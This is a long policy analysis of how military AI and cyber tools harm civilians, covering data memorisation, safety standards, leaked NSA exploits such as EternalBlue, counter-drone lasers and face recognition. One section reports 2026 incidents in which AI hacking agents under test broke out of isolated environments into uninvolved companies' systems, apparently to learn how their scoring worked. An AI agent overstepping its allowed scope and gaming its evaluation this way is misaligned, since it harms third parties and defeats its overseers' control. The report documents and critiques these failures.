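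The paper therefore gives good evidence that models contain personal data and that attackers can extract some of it. Its main conclusion is that this gives adversaries a useful new way to choose targets, but it documents no case of this happening. A foreign intelligence service can already buy location records or search social media, and these sources are usually more current than the data a model has memorized. A language model could still make such a service much faster, because it can read millions of posts, far more than any staff of analysts could.

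This danger would remain even if the United States stopped using commercial models in its own armed forces, because an adversary could still use public models. It is therefore a reason to limit what companies do with personal data, but a poor reason to restrict military AI. The paper itself proposes such limits, and notes that a 2024 executive order restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries but does not cover models trained on that data.

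### Lower safety standards

Finally, Khlaaf and West argue that the rush to adopt military AI is weakening standards that engineers built up over decades, and that civilian systems may inherit these weaker standards.

Khlaaf and West start from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the formal study of risk. He held that experts should measure a danger and that the public, through democratic institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which Khlaaf and West take as evidence that rivalry does not justify going without a limit. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which appeared after their paper, includes no comparable figure for AI.

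Engineers often express a limit on failures as a *safety integrity level*. At the lowest of the four levels, a safety function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Maven's published accuracy in recognising objects, about 60 per cent, would be far outside even the lowest level if nobody checked its output. Analysts would have to catch three out of every four errors to bring the failure rate down to 10 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the figure is old and recognising objects is not a safety function in the engineering sense, but it shows how much such a system depends on the people who check it.

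The paper is most convincing about how the meaning of "safety case" has changed. A safety case has traditionally been an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and West show that AI companies use the term much more loosely and often test general abilities instead of one defined use. They point out that nobody certifies a vehicle as safe in general, and that aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements.

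Their claim that civilians will inherit weaker standards has much less support. They write that lax military practice "may imprint" itself on fields such as policing and energy, but give no example of this happening. To link military and civilian standards, they cite a 2018 presentation whose title refers to NATO's use of civil standards, which is influence in the opposite direction. A better precedent would be failure modes and effects analysis, a method of listing how each part of a machine can fail. The U.S. military introduced it in the 1940s, and carmakers and other civilian industries later adopted it. Engineering practices can therefore spread from the military to civilian industry, although the one in this example was a careful practice.

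The Pentagon can accept a faulty image classifier without obliging a civilian regulator to approve the same program for an airliner. Lower military standards may be more likely to reach civilians through developers, because a company that drops a slow test to satisfy its military customer may not restore it for other customers. This is speculation, and evidence for it would have to come from the developers' own testing records.

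Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard for military AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Rejecting it is reasonable for a nuclear reactor, since no group of people could do a reactor's job. It is harder to defend for target selection, where the alternative to software is an officer who also makes fatal mistakes. Their objection is stronger when nobody has fairly compared the software with officers, as is still usually the case for targeting tools.

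### What keeps the versions apart

Several barriers already exist between military and civilian models. Companies make separate versions for governments. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Many military systems also run on classified networks with no connection to the internet. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Microsoft had installed a version of GPT-4 on such a network for American intelligence agencies, and that the model could read their files but not learn from them. A model on such a network cannot pass anything to the public version by itself, so someone would have to carry the data out.

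These barriers do not fix flaws in the base model. A separate copy on a secure network still contains any flaws introduced during the developer's training, including any caused by poisoned data.

On 8 September 2026 the Pentagon added rules for its software in *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026). Staff may not enter non-public information, such as code or technical drawings, into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and has its approval. Vendors whose AI tools help write the department's proprietary software must also guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train any public or outside model. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, interprets these provisions as a response to fears that commercial tools could leak sensitive information.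 The ban on training also protects the public, because it blocks the most direct way for military data to alter a civilian model.

However, the ban on training covers only tools for developing software. It does not apply when an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise intelligence reports, although other rules or contracts may apply. Components of the department can also request exceptions. The rules require that officials be able to audit how a tool is used, but such an audit might not reveal that a company had broken its promise inside its own training process.

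Other provisions address some of the critics' complaints. For each AI-enabled capability, officials must set performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey could not confirm that their projects had this kind of monitoring. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test software. These records give investigators a place to start when something goes wrong, but they do not show what a vendor trained its model on, so they fall short of the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues want.

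The rules restrict data sharing but encourage teams to share code. Teams must consider existing, open-source and commercial software before developing anything new. The Department of War also encourages them to publish code under licences that let anyone use and change it, provided the code has no specific military or space use and is not otherwise sensitive. Code with a military use may circulate only within the department. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, teams must remove personal information and other sensitive data before releasing code.

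If a coding assistant tends to write the same weak password check for everyone who asks, it may put that weakness into both an army's payroll program and a bank's website. If the army publishes its program, other organisations can copy the weakness. The department tries to prevent this by treating AI-written code as unverified and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety or security. Publication also lets outsiders find and fix mistakes, which is a large part of the case for open-source software. Reuse therefore spreads both faults and fixes, and which effect is greater depends on how quickly someone finds a fault and whether every user installs the fix.

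### Separate models for the military

Khlaaf and her colleagues suggest it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models completely. They ask governments to assess whether a model built without commercial sources is feasible and would be more accurate, but they do not demand this insulation. They concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe its answers might still extract its data.

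The cheaper way to separate military from civilian models is to give the army its own copy of a commercial model and prohibit transferring anything from that copy back to the original. A more expensive way is to train a new model from scratch on data the army has chosen.

| Danger to civilians who use the public model | Separate copy, nothing returned | Separately trained military model |
|---|---|---|
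| Flaw in the base model | Does not remove it | Does not remove it from the public model |
| Poison aimed at the army | Does not remove the motive | Removes most of the motive |
| Change caused by military fine-tuning | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Personal data that adversaries can use | Does not remove it | Does not remove it |
| Lower safety standards | Does not prevent them | Does not prevent them |

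The cheaper way to separate military and civilian models addresses the danger that most clearly comes from military use, which is that a changed model or its data could return to civilian use. The only clear benefit the more expensive way adds for civilians is that a hostile state would have less reason to poison their model. The army would gain more, because it would know where its data came from and would not inherit any poisoning from the developer's model.

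A military that built its own model would gain less independence than it might expect for the price. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models from different companies agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points less often than models from the same company, other things being equal. A military model trained on the same web pages as other models would probably repeat many of their mistakes. One trained only on carefully documented sources might avoid some of them, but would have far less training data.

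Khlaaf and her colleagues do not estimate the cost. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027 if the trend continued. A rich country could afford that, but it would also have to hire scarce engineers away from the companies and train a new model every year or so to keep up. If it fell behind and its older model was worse at telling a school from a barracks, a precaution partly meant to protect civilians elsewhere would put people near the fighting at greater risk.

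The Pentagon's current rule, by contrast, is to buy a commercial product first, modify it if necessary and develop something new only as a last resort, according to *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026). In an Army trial of AI agents, Green began turning about 60,000 pages of law and regulation into a database that agents can search. He wants the Pentagon to build nearly all its applications itself, and expects this to cost a fraction of what it spends now, though he gives no figures. But he would build them on models that the Pentagon pays companies to use, so military and civilian users would still share the same base models.

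Clearly separating military models from civilian ones might also reduce uncertainty between rival states. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make it simple to adapt civilian systems for military use, so governments cannot easily tell what a rival is building. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help to sort wounded soldiers, and computers that simulate the climate could be used for war planning. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, fears that this uncertainty could lead to misunderstanding and escalation. Separation would help only if rivals could verify it, and a government that wanted to cheat could quickly convert a civilian model to military use.

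For most military work, the cheaper separation seems the better choice. A ban on returning data or changed models to the public version would cost little, and the Pentagon has already written part of one for its software tools. Extending it to planning and intelligence tools would close the gap in the September rules. For the few systems that help choose targets, an army could also pay for a check that does not depend on the same base model. People with their own sources of information would preferably do this check, since a second commercial model may well make the same mistake.

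## Cyber weapons and AI agents that reached uninvolved systems

Armies and civilians shared software long before they shared AI models, and a flaw in that software has hurt people who had no part in any conflict. EternalBlue, a hacking tool that contained no AI, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. Security researchers and former officials attribute it to the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. In 2017, after the NSA had lost control of the tool, attackers used it in two malware outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya.

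### How an NSA tool reached hospitals

The NSA reportedly knew about the flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft, which would have fixed it and made the agency's EternalBlue tool useless. After discovering that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers failed to find a buyer and published EternalBlue on 14 April, along with other NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

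Other people quickly used the tools. By May, one of the tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017). WannaCry followed on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped it from locking any more. The American and British governments blame North Korea for the attack.

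Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the U.S. military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", Fortune (2017) reported. The leak was worse in one way, because a thief can fire a missile only once but anyone can copy a program. But it was also less dangerous in that Microsoft could block the program by patching Windows, and had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry.

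Many hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) had not installed Microsoft's patch. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. The health service's IT body had sent warnings in March and April but could not make hospitals act on them. It had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed. The NHS therefore shares the blame with the NSA and with Microsoft, which sold the faulty product.

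WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts, although the NHS was not a specific target. It locked 34 of them out of their devices, and others shut down email and other systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

The UK government estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, made up of £73 million for IT work and £19 million in lost care. Both figures are rough because nobody collected the costs systematically, and the £19 million assumes that the attack disrupted 1 per cent of care for a week. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead and found £5.9 million of lost activity at the infected trusts, where admissions fell by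 about 6 per cent. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out IT repairs, family doctors and the trusts that WannaCry did not infect.

It is unknown whether the WannaCry attack killed anyone. Ghafur and colleagues counted deaths in emergency departments and found no significant change. They estimated about 11 fewer deaths than normal that week, but the margin of error ran from 48 fewer to 27 more, so they could have missed a few extra deaths. At least 139 people with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled, and any harm from that delay would have appeared later. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study mainly about another question, found that WannaCry's impact on a hospital was associated with a higher mortality index for 2017. One bad week is unlikely to explain a difference over a whole year, and hospitals with outdated computers may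 have had other problems that raised mortality.

### NotPetya and Stuxnet

On 27 June 2017, attackers used EternalBlue again to help spread NotPetya, which made computers unusable. The White House blamed the Russian military, called the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. Russia denied responsibility. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The prosecutors alleged that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. One was Heritage Valley, a hospital network in Pennsylvania, which could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week.

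NotPetya is a useful test of the premise that harm from military tools falls mainly on the enemy. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. NetSec.News repeats a later estimate that the worldwide total was above $10 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 80 per cent of $10 billion would be about 7 per cent of Ukraine's economic output that year. ESET's share may be a count of infected computers instead of money. By either measure, the premise holds only if every business and office in Ukraine counts as the enemy. Outside Ukraine, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. The NSA's lost tool does not account for all of this damage, because NotPetya also had other ways of spreading.

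Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, spread widely but did bystanders little harm. Press investigations attribute it to the United States and Israel, which reportedly used it to wreck machines that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, around 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The oil company Chevron later said that it had found Stuxnet on its network but had suffered no damage. Stuxnet's designers wrote it to interfere only with a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so on almost any other computer the only harm was the trouble of removing it. Designers can therefore limit the damage a cyber weapon does even if they can't control its spread. EternalBlue had no such limit, because it only provided a way into other computers, and whoever had it could use it to deliver any harmful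 program.

### The same software on every side

These attacks reached bystanders because attackers, targets and bystanders all run the same software. A flaw in Windows, like a flaw in a common base model, is present in every copy, including those used by a foreign ministry and a hospital. Microsoft cannot repair only the hospital's copy, because the ministry can install the same update. An agency that wants to keep its access to the ministry's computers therefore has to leave the hospital's vulnerable too.

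The NSA has tried to manage this conflict by keeping flaws that it believes only it can exploit, an idea known as "nobody but us". There is a serious case for keeping some of them, since information from a foreign network might prevent a deadly attack. In November 2017 the White House published rules for weighing such benefits against the public's safety, though individual decisions usually stay secret. But others can exploit the same flaw if they steal the NSA's tool or learn from its use. A Chinese hacking group was reportedly using the same exploit by March 2016, a year before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

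AI makes software flaws less likely to stay secret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic expects comparable tools to be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. If an NSA analyst finds a flaw with such a model, a rival with a similar model can probably find it too.

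AI may also leave civilians less time to protect themselves. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the U.S. Air Force's cyber units, said that AI agents can now prepare an attack in minutes or seconds, when this used to take months or years (ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*). He gave no measurements, and he was arguing for faster defences. But the WannaCry dates suggest how much time civilians could lose. WannaCry came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. If the attackers had needed only a day, hospitals would have had about one month instead of two to install Microsoft's patch.

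An AI agent can also work out its own route, so its operators may not know which systems it will try to enter. WannaCry, by contrast, spread by a fixed method, and engineers who had read its code could tell what it would do next.

### Tests that escaped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in what should have been an isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they got out and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers and had nothing to do with the agents' task. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

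Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face therefore had to deal with an intrusion into its live systems for about a week before OpenAI identified the likely source. The known harm was to Hugging Face's security, and there is no public sign that anyone was physically hurt.

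Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July, when it said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Harmful code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

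All of these incidents happened in companies' own tests, not in military operations, so they don't show that any military agent has attacked a bystander. The companies did not report how many comparable tests stayed within bounds, so the failure rate is unknown. But the agents had been told to hack, which made their task closer to a military cyber unit's than to an office assistant's. The companies running the tests had also built the models and had strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment.

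An army could supervise its agents more closely than OpenAI did, but it could not always isolate them, because an agent sent against an enemy has to work on real networks. An enemy's computers connect to those of suppliers, internet companies and perhaps hospitals, some of them in countries not at war. OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of another goal, and a military agent could likewise harm a third party while pursuing a legitimate target. A list of forbidden targets would help only if the agent reliably obeyed it or a separate control enforced it.

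Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI can complete an intrusion on its own, and urges the United States to speed up its use of AI agents for attack and defence. Booz Allen, a government contractor, has a commercial interest in that advice. The incident supports the report's claim about AI's ability, but it also supports more caution about offensive agents, since the attack succeeded against an organisation that OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack.

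### What is known about military and intelligence use

The most discussed case is the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a June 2026 Financial Times story which reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to help it adapt the model. The arrangement continued even though the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its contracts. A person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

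The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and it is unclear whether anyone has used Mythos in a live operation. Some headlines went further, including that of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which adds that the operations are against China and Iran. The article mentions those countries only as places where the model could be used. Politico has also reported, citing three unnamed people, that the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command set up a joint task force to put commercial models on their most secret networks.

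In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that his staff were using AI agents in missions to secure, defend "or attack the network" (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). He said a human currently safeguards all of this work, and he described no actual attack involving an agent. The agents trained in a closed test environment before the command gradually let them work on the Army's own network.

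Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. This is encouraging, but it is the commander's own assessment of a programme then six months old, whose agents he said are "only allowed to do so much". He plans to loosen the limits step by step as the agents prove reliable, which is sensible if people measure the results at each step. Good behaviour under close supervision is still weak evidence of what an agent will do with more freedom, because the supervisor may have corrected its mistakes before they mattered.

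The Army also wants agents that respond to an intrusion before a person can. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, said that its current monitoring system detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time. A false alarm could also lead an agent to cut off a computer that soldiers need. If the agents stay on the Army's own network, most of the harm from these errors would fall on the Army.

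Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff also built and used AI agents, with help from OpenAI, in a November 2026 exercise. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August.

Pugh argues that the Army cannot hold back from using AI out of fear, because attackers will use it whatever rules the Army adopts. That is a good reason to build defensive agents, but a weaker one for building offensive agents. Breaking into an attacker's servers can sometimes stop an attack, but it does not secure the hospital computers that the next attacker will try to break into.

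### Finding flaws in order to repair them

Defenders of these models reply that the models help repair civilian software as well as attack it. The Windows flaw behind EternalBlue went unrepaired for years while the NSA knew about it. With a model like Mythos, Microsoft might have found the flaw first, and the tool the Shadow Brokers stole would no longer have worked on updated computers.

Some evidence already supports this reply. Anthropic gave Mythos to companies including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. By the time of the Financial Times story, the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The NSA has reportedly benefited too. Despite its alarming title, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly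 Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) describes the agency finding weaknesses in its own systems through tests it ran for that purpose.

The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and counts flaws that people found. Finding a flaw is only the first step in removing it. The software's maker then has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. In the WannaCry attack, the NHS had failed to install the patch. Millions of computers were still open to EternalBlue in late 2018, more than a year and a half after Microsoft released its patch. Many new patches could even increase the danger for a time to users who are slow to install them, because a published patch gives attackers a clue to what was wrong.

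AI is therefore likely to protect well-run companies sooner than hospitals with old equipment and few IT staff. It could help hospitals more if it also made security updates easier to install, for example by checking in advance whether an update would break an old scanner. Counting vulnerable computers before and after each update would measure how much protection civilians gained.

If the NSA uses Mythos to search for flaws, each time it finds one in widely used software it will have to decide whether to report it to the maker or keep it secret, as it did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. There is no public figure for how many such flaws it has found or how many it has reported. The NSA has less reason to keep them secret than it had before 2017, because rivals with similar models may soon find the same flaws.

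## Military counter-drone and surveillance tools used at home

A military tool can affect the public at home without an accident if officials choose to use it there. Border officers have fired an Army laser over Texas, and American police identify suspects with face recognition, which the Pentagon paid researchers to develop in the 1990s. WannaCry, by contrast, reached English hospitals only because the NSA had lost control of EternalBlue.

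### A party balloon over El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all flights below 18,000 feet around El Paso, Texas. It planned a ten-day closure but reopened the airspace after about eight hours. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, reported that the closure covered a 10-mile zone around an airport with about 100 flights a day, in a city of nearly 700,000 people.

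The day before, someone had fired a laser at what now appears to have been a foil party balloon. An unnamed official said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border police, use the weapon against what officers believed was a Mexican drug cartel's drone, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). The Army had lent CBP the laser, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026).

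Other details are disputed. DroneXL (2026) says the military did the shooting, and cites one source's count of four balloons and CBS's confirmation of at least one. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser did not hit any target. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the closure on a cartel drone, but Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said officials had given Congress a different explanation. Duffy's explanation also fits poorly with a general's 2024 testimony that drones crossed the border more than a thousand times a month, since such crossings do not normally close airports.

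The more likely reason is that the FAA did not yet know whether the laser was safe near airliners. It had arranged to discuss the risks with the Pentagon on 20 February, but the Pentagon wanted to use the weapon sooner. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, then closed the airspace without telling the White House, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP. His order would have expired on 21 February, the day after the planned meeting.

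Airlines cancelled more than a dozen flights, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. Nobody is known to have been hurt. All of the known disruption came from the closure rather than the laser, but Bedford's alternative was to let airliners fly near a weapon his agency had not assessed. He would not have faced that choice if the meeting had taken place before anyone fired the laser.

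Two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the south-east, used the same type of laser to shoot down a drone that seemed threatening but belonged to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace, and in June the New Mexico congressman Gabe Vasquez was still seeking an official report on the El Paso closure, as Lopez (2026) reported in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*.

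### What AI had to do with it

The misidentification at El Paso involved a military weapon, but it is not known to be a failure of AI. The laser's manufacturer, AV, advertises "advanced AI" that helps it track, identify and engage targets, in *Locust Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2026). TWZ's *This is the LOCUST laser that reportedly prompted closing El Paso’s airspace* reports that the weapon has ordinary and infrared cameras, and that other sensors can direct it towards a target. But no public account shows that software labelled the balloon a drone, and an officer may have made that judgement from a screen.

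Better automation might not have helped. An AV executive said that when an operator presses the fire button, the laser fires only if the system confirms that the beam points away from protected zones, that its parts are working and that it has locked onto a target. None of the checks he listed determines whether the target is a drone or whose drone it is, so a laser locked onto a party balloon or a CBP drone could pass them all.

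These checks are meant to protect passing aircraft, and the evidence on that risk is better. In March, the Pentagon and the FAA tested the laser in New Mexico. They fired it from its maximum effective range at the body of a grounded Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds and found no structural damage. C4ISRNET reports that the automatic shut-off also worked consistently. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the system did not "pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". Tests on an empty fuselage cannot show how the beam would affect a pilot's eyes, so the FAA's conclusion depends partly on the shut-off working.

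The laser may also make people safer. It is less likely to harm bystanders than a missile, which can fall on a house, or a jammer, which can disrupt an airliner's navigation. Military officials credited it with downing 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity at the border fell by 75 per cent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). But at a thousand crossings a month, 11 drones would be about 2 per cent of two weeks' traffic, so downing them can't explain most of the fall. Smugglers may have kept their drones away or sent them elsewhere. The officials' figures also don't include how often operators fired at the wrong thing.

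### The Pentagon's rules for faster approval

Hegseth had already given commanders more discretion to defend military airspace at home against drones in December 2025, when he replaced about ten older memoranda with one, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. On 28 September 2026, seven months after El Paso, he signed another memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his promise that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. ExecutiveGov and a Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer set out the September memorandum's main rules.

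- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office.
- The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also use relevant clearances from other commands and federal agencies.
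- Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim approval while the rest of the paperwork continues.

There is a good case for much of this. A drone can carry explosives into a crowd, and testing an identical laser separately for five offices would reveal little. But a refusal needs a signed explanation, while the release mentions no such requirement for an approval, which gives an unsure official a reason to approve.

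How much the memorandum reduces safety depends on what counts as the same use. A laser fired near an airport may be identical to one fired over a desert test range, but there is far more behind the target that the beam could hit. Similarly, a software update can change which objects the system classifies as drones while the hardware stays the same. A strict reviewer would treat either the new location or the update as a material change and review the system again, but a reviewer under pressure to avoid delay might not.

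According to the release, the memorandum does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety" or change the existing rules on using these systems. An officer therefore cannot cite it as permission for a dangerous shot. However, the February dispute was about whether the laser was dangerous. DroneXL reports that one side argued it had already met the legal requirements for using the laser, and the FAA disagreed. A promise not to compromise safety would not have settled that dispute, because it does not establish who decides what is safe.

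Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections remove references to a deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. Nothing reported about the corrections suggests that Hegseth had reconsidered the balance between speed and safety.

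Four days later, the Pentagon and four other departments announced an agreement that gives the FAA a clearer role. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks a risk needs more protection, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. This should make another surprise less likely. But the departments did not publish the agreement, and their announcement does not give the FAA power to forbid a shot. If the Pentagon insists on firing, the FAA may again have to ground flights to protect passengers.

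### Face recognition from the Pentagon to the police

AI's role is much clearer in face recognition. A program turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a database. From 1993 to 1997, the Pentagon's counterdrug technology office sponsored a programme called FERET, which paid for research, collected more than 14,000 photographs of 1,199 people and tested competing programs on them. Today's programs use neural networks and probably share little code with those of the 1990s, so police face recognition came from military-funded research rather than from a finished military product.

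The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that helped run FERET, still tests face recognition. In 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST published tests of 189 programs. When comparing two photographs, many programs wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white. This gap varied greatly between programs, and some of the most accurate had almost no gap when searching a database. Military funding therefore helped create both face recognition and the practice of testing that exposed its errors.

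Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, was the victim of one such error. In 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a poor security camera image of the thief through a face recognition program, which searched about 49 million photographs and suggested the one on Williams's old driving licence as a match. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. He had not been in the shop, and prosecutors dropped the case.

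The size of the database made a wrong match likely. If a program wrongly matched only one photograph in a million, a search of 49 million would still produce about 49 wrong matches, and the thief might not be in the database at all. As a further check, the police showed a security contractor a photo line-up that included Williams's picture. She had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the same video, so she, like the program, was likely to pick him because he looked like the man on the screen.

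By early 2025, police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after face-recognition matches, according to a count by The Washington Post. The true number may be higher, because suspects may never learn that police used the technology. The error rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many searches police make or how many lead to the right person.

Immigration officers now use a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people in the street and search government databases for their names and immigration status. The news site 404 Media, citing testimony by a CBP official, reported in January 2026 that officers had scanned a detained woman twice and received two different names, both wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, has said that officials told his staff a match was "definitive" and could outweigh a birth certificate.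 If officers treat matches this way, a wrong one could lead them to detain a citizen who is carrying proof of citizenship.

### What Homeland Security's AI directive permits

DHS, which employs those immigration officers, revised its main AI directive in 2026. According to MeriTalk, the department still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. But its chief AI officer can now waive "any requirement" of the directive, including its prohibitions on certain uses.

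The chief AI officer must consult other officials and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. A waiver cannot override the law, regulations or government-wide policy. These limits matter most for arrests, because the Constitution already requires adequate grounds for them, but less where the directive is stricter than the law, because the chief AI officer can waive the extra protection. There is no public evidence that anyone has used this power to allow a prohibited use.

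The department also changed when a person must oversee an AI system. The 2025 version required human oversight for any AI that affected people's safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or safety, which it calls "high impact" use. A face match that leads directly to an arrest should qualify. But officers who describe the match as only a lead could argue that it was not a principal basis and needed no special oversight.

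Williams's arrest shows that a ban on relying *solely* on AI may achieve little. The Detroit police had a program's match and a witness's identification, so they could say they had not relied on the program alone. In 2024 Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and accepted a stricter rule. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face-recognition match followed by a photo line-up, and they need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold such a line-up. A similar rule at DHS would prevent officers from treating a false match and the mistaken identification it led to as two separate pieces of evidence.

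### Whether methods used abroad come home

In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that methods a government uses to control people abroad tend to return home. Officials can experiment more freely in a foreign country because its inhabitants cannot vote them out and usually cannot sue them. The methods come back in three ways: people who learned them abroad take jobs at home, those people change the organisations they join, and domestic buyers purchase equipment developed for war.

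One of their examples is Ralph Van Deman, an American officer who helped build an intelligence network in the occupied Philippines around 1900. He drew on that experience during the First World War, when he ran Army intelligence in Washington, which spied on Americans suspected of disloyalty.

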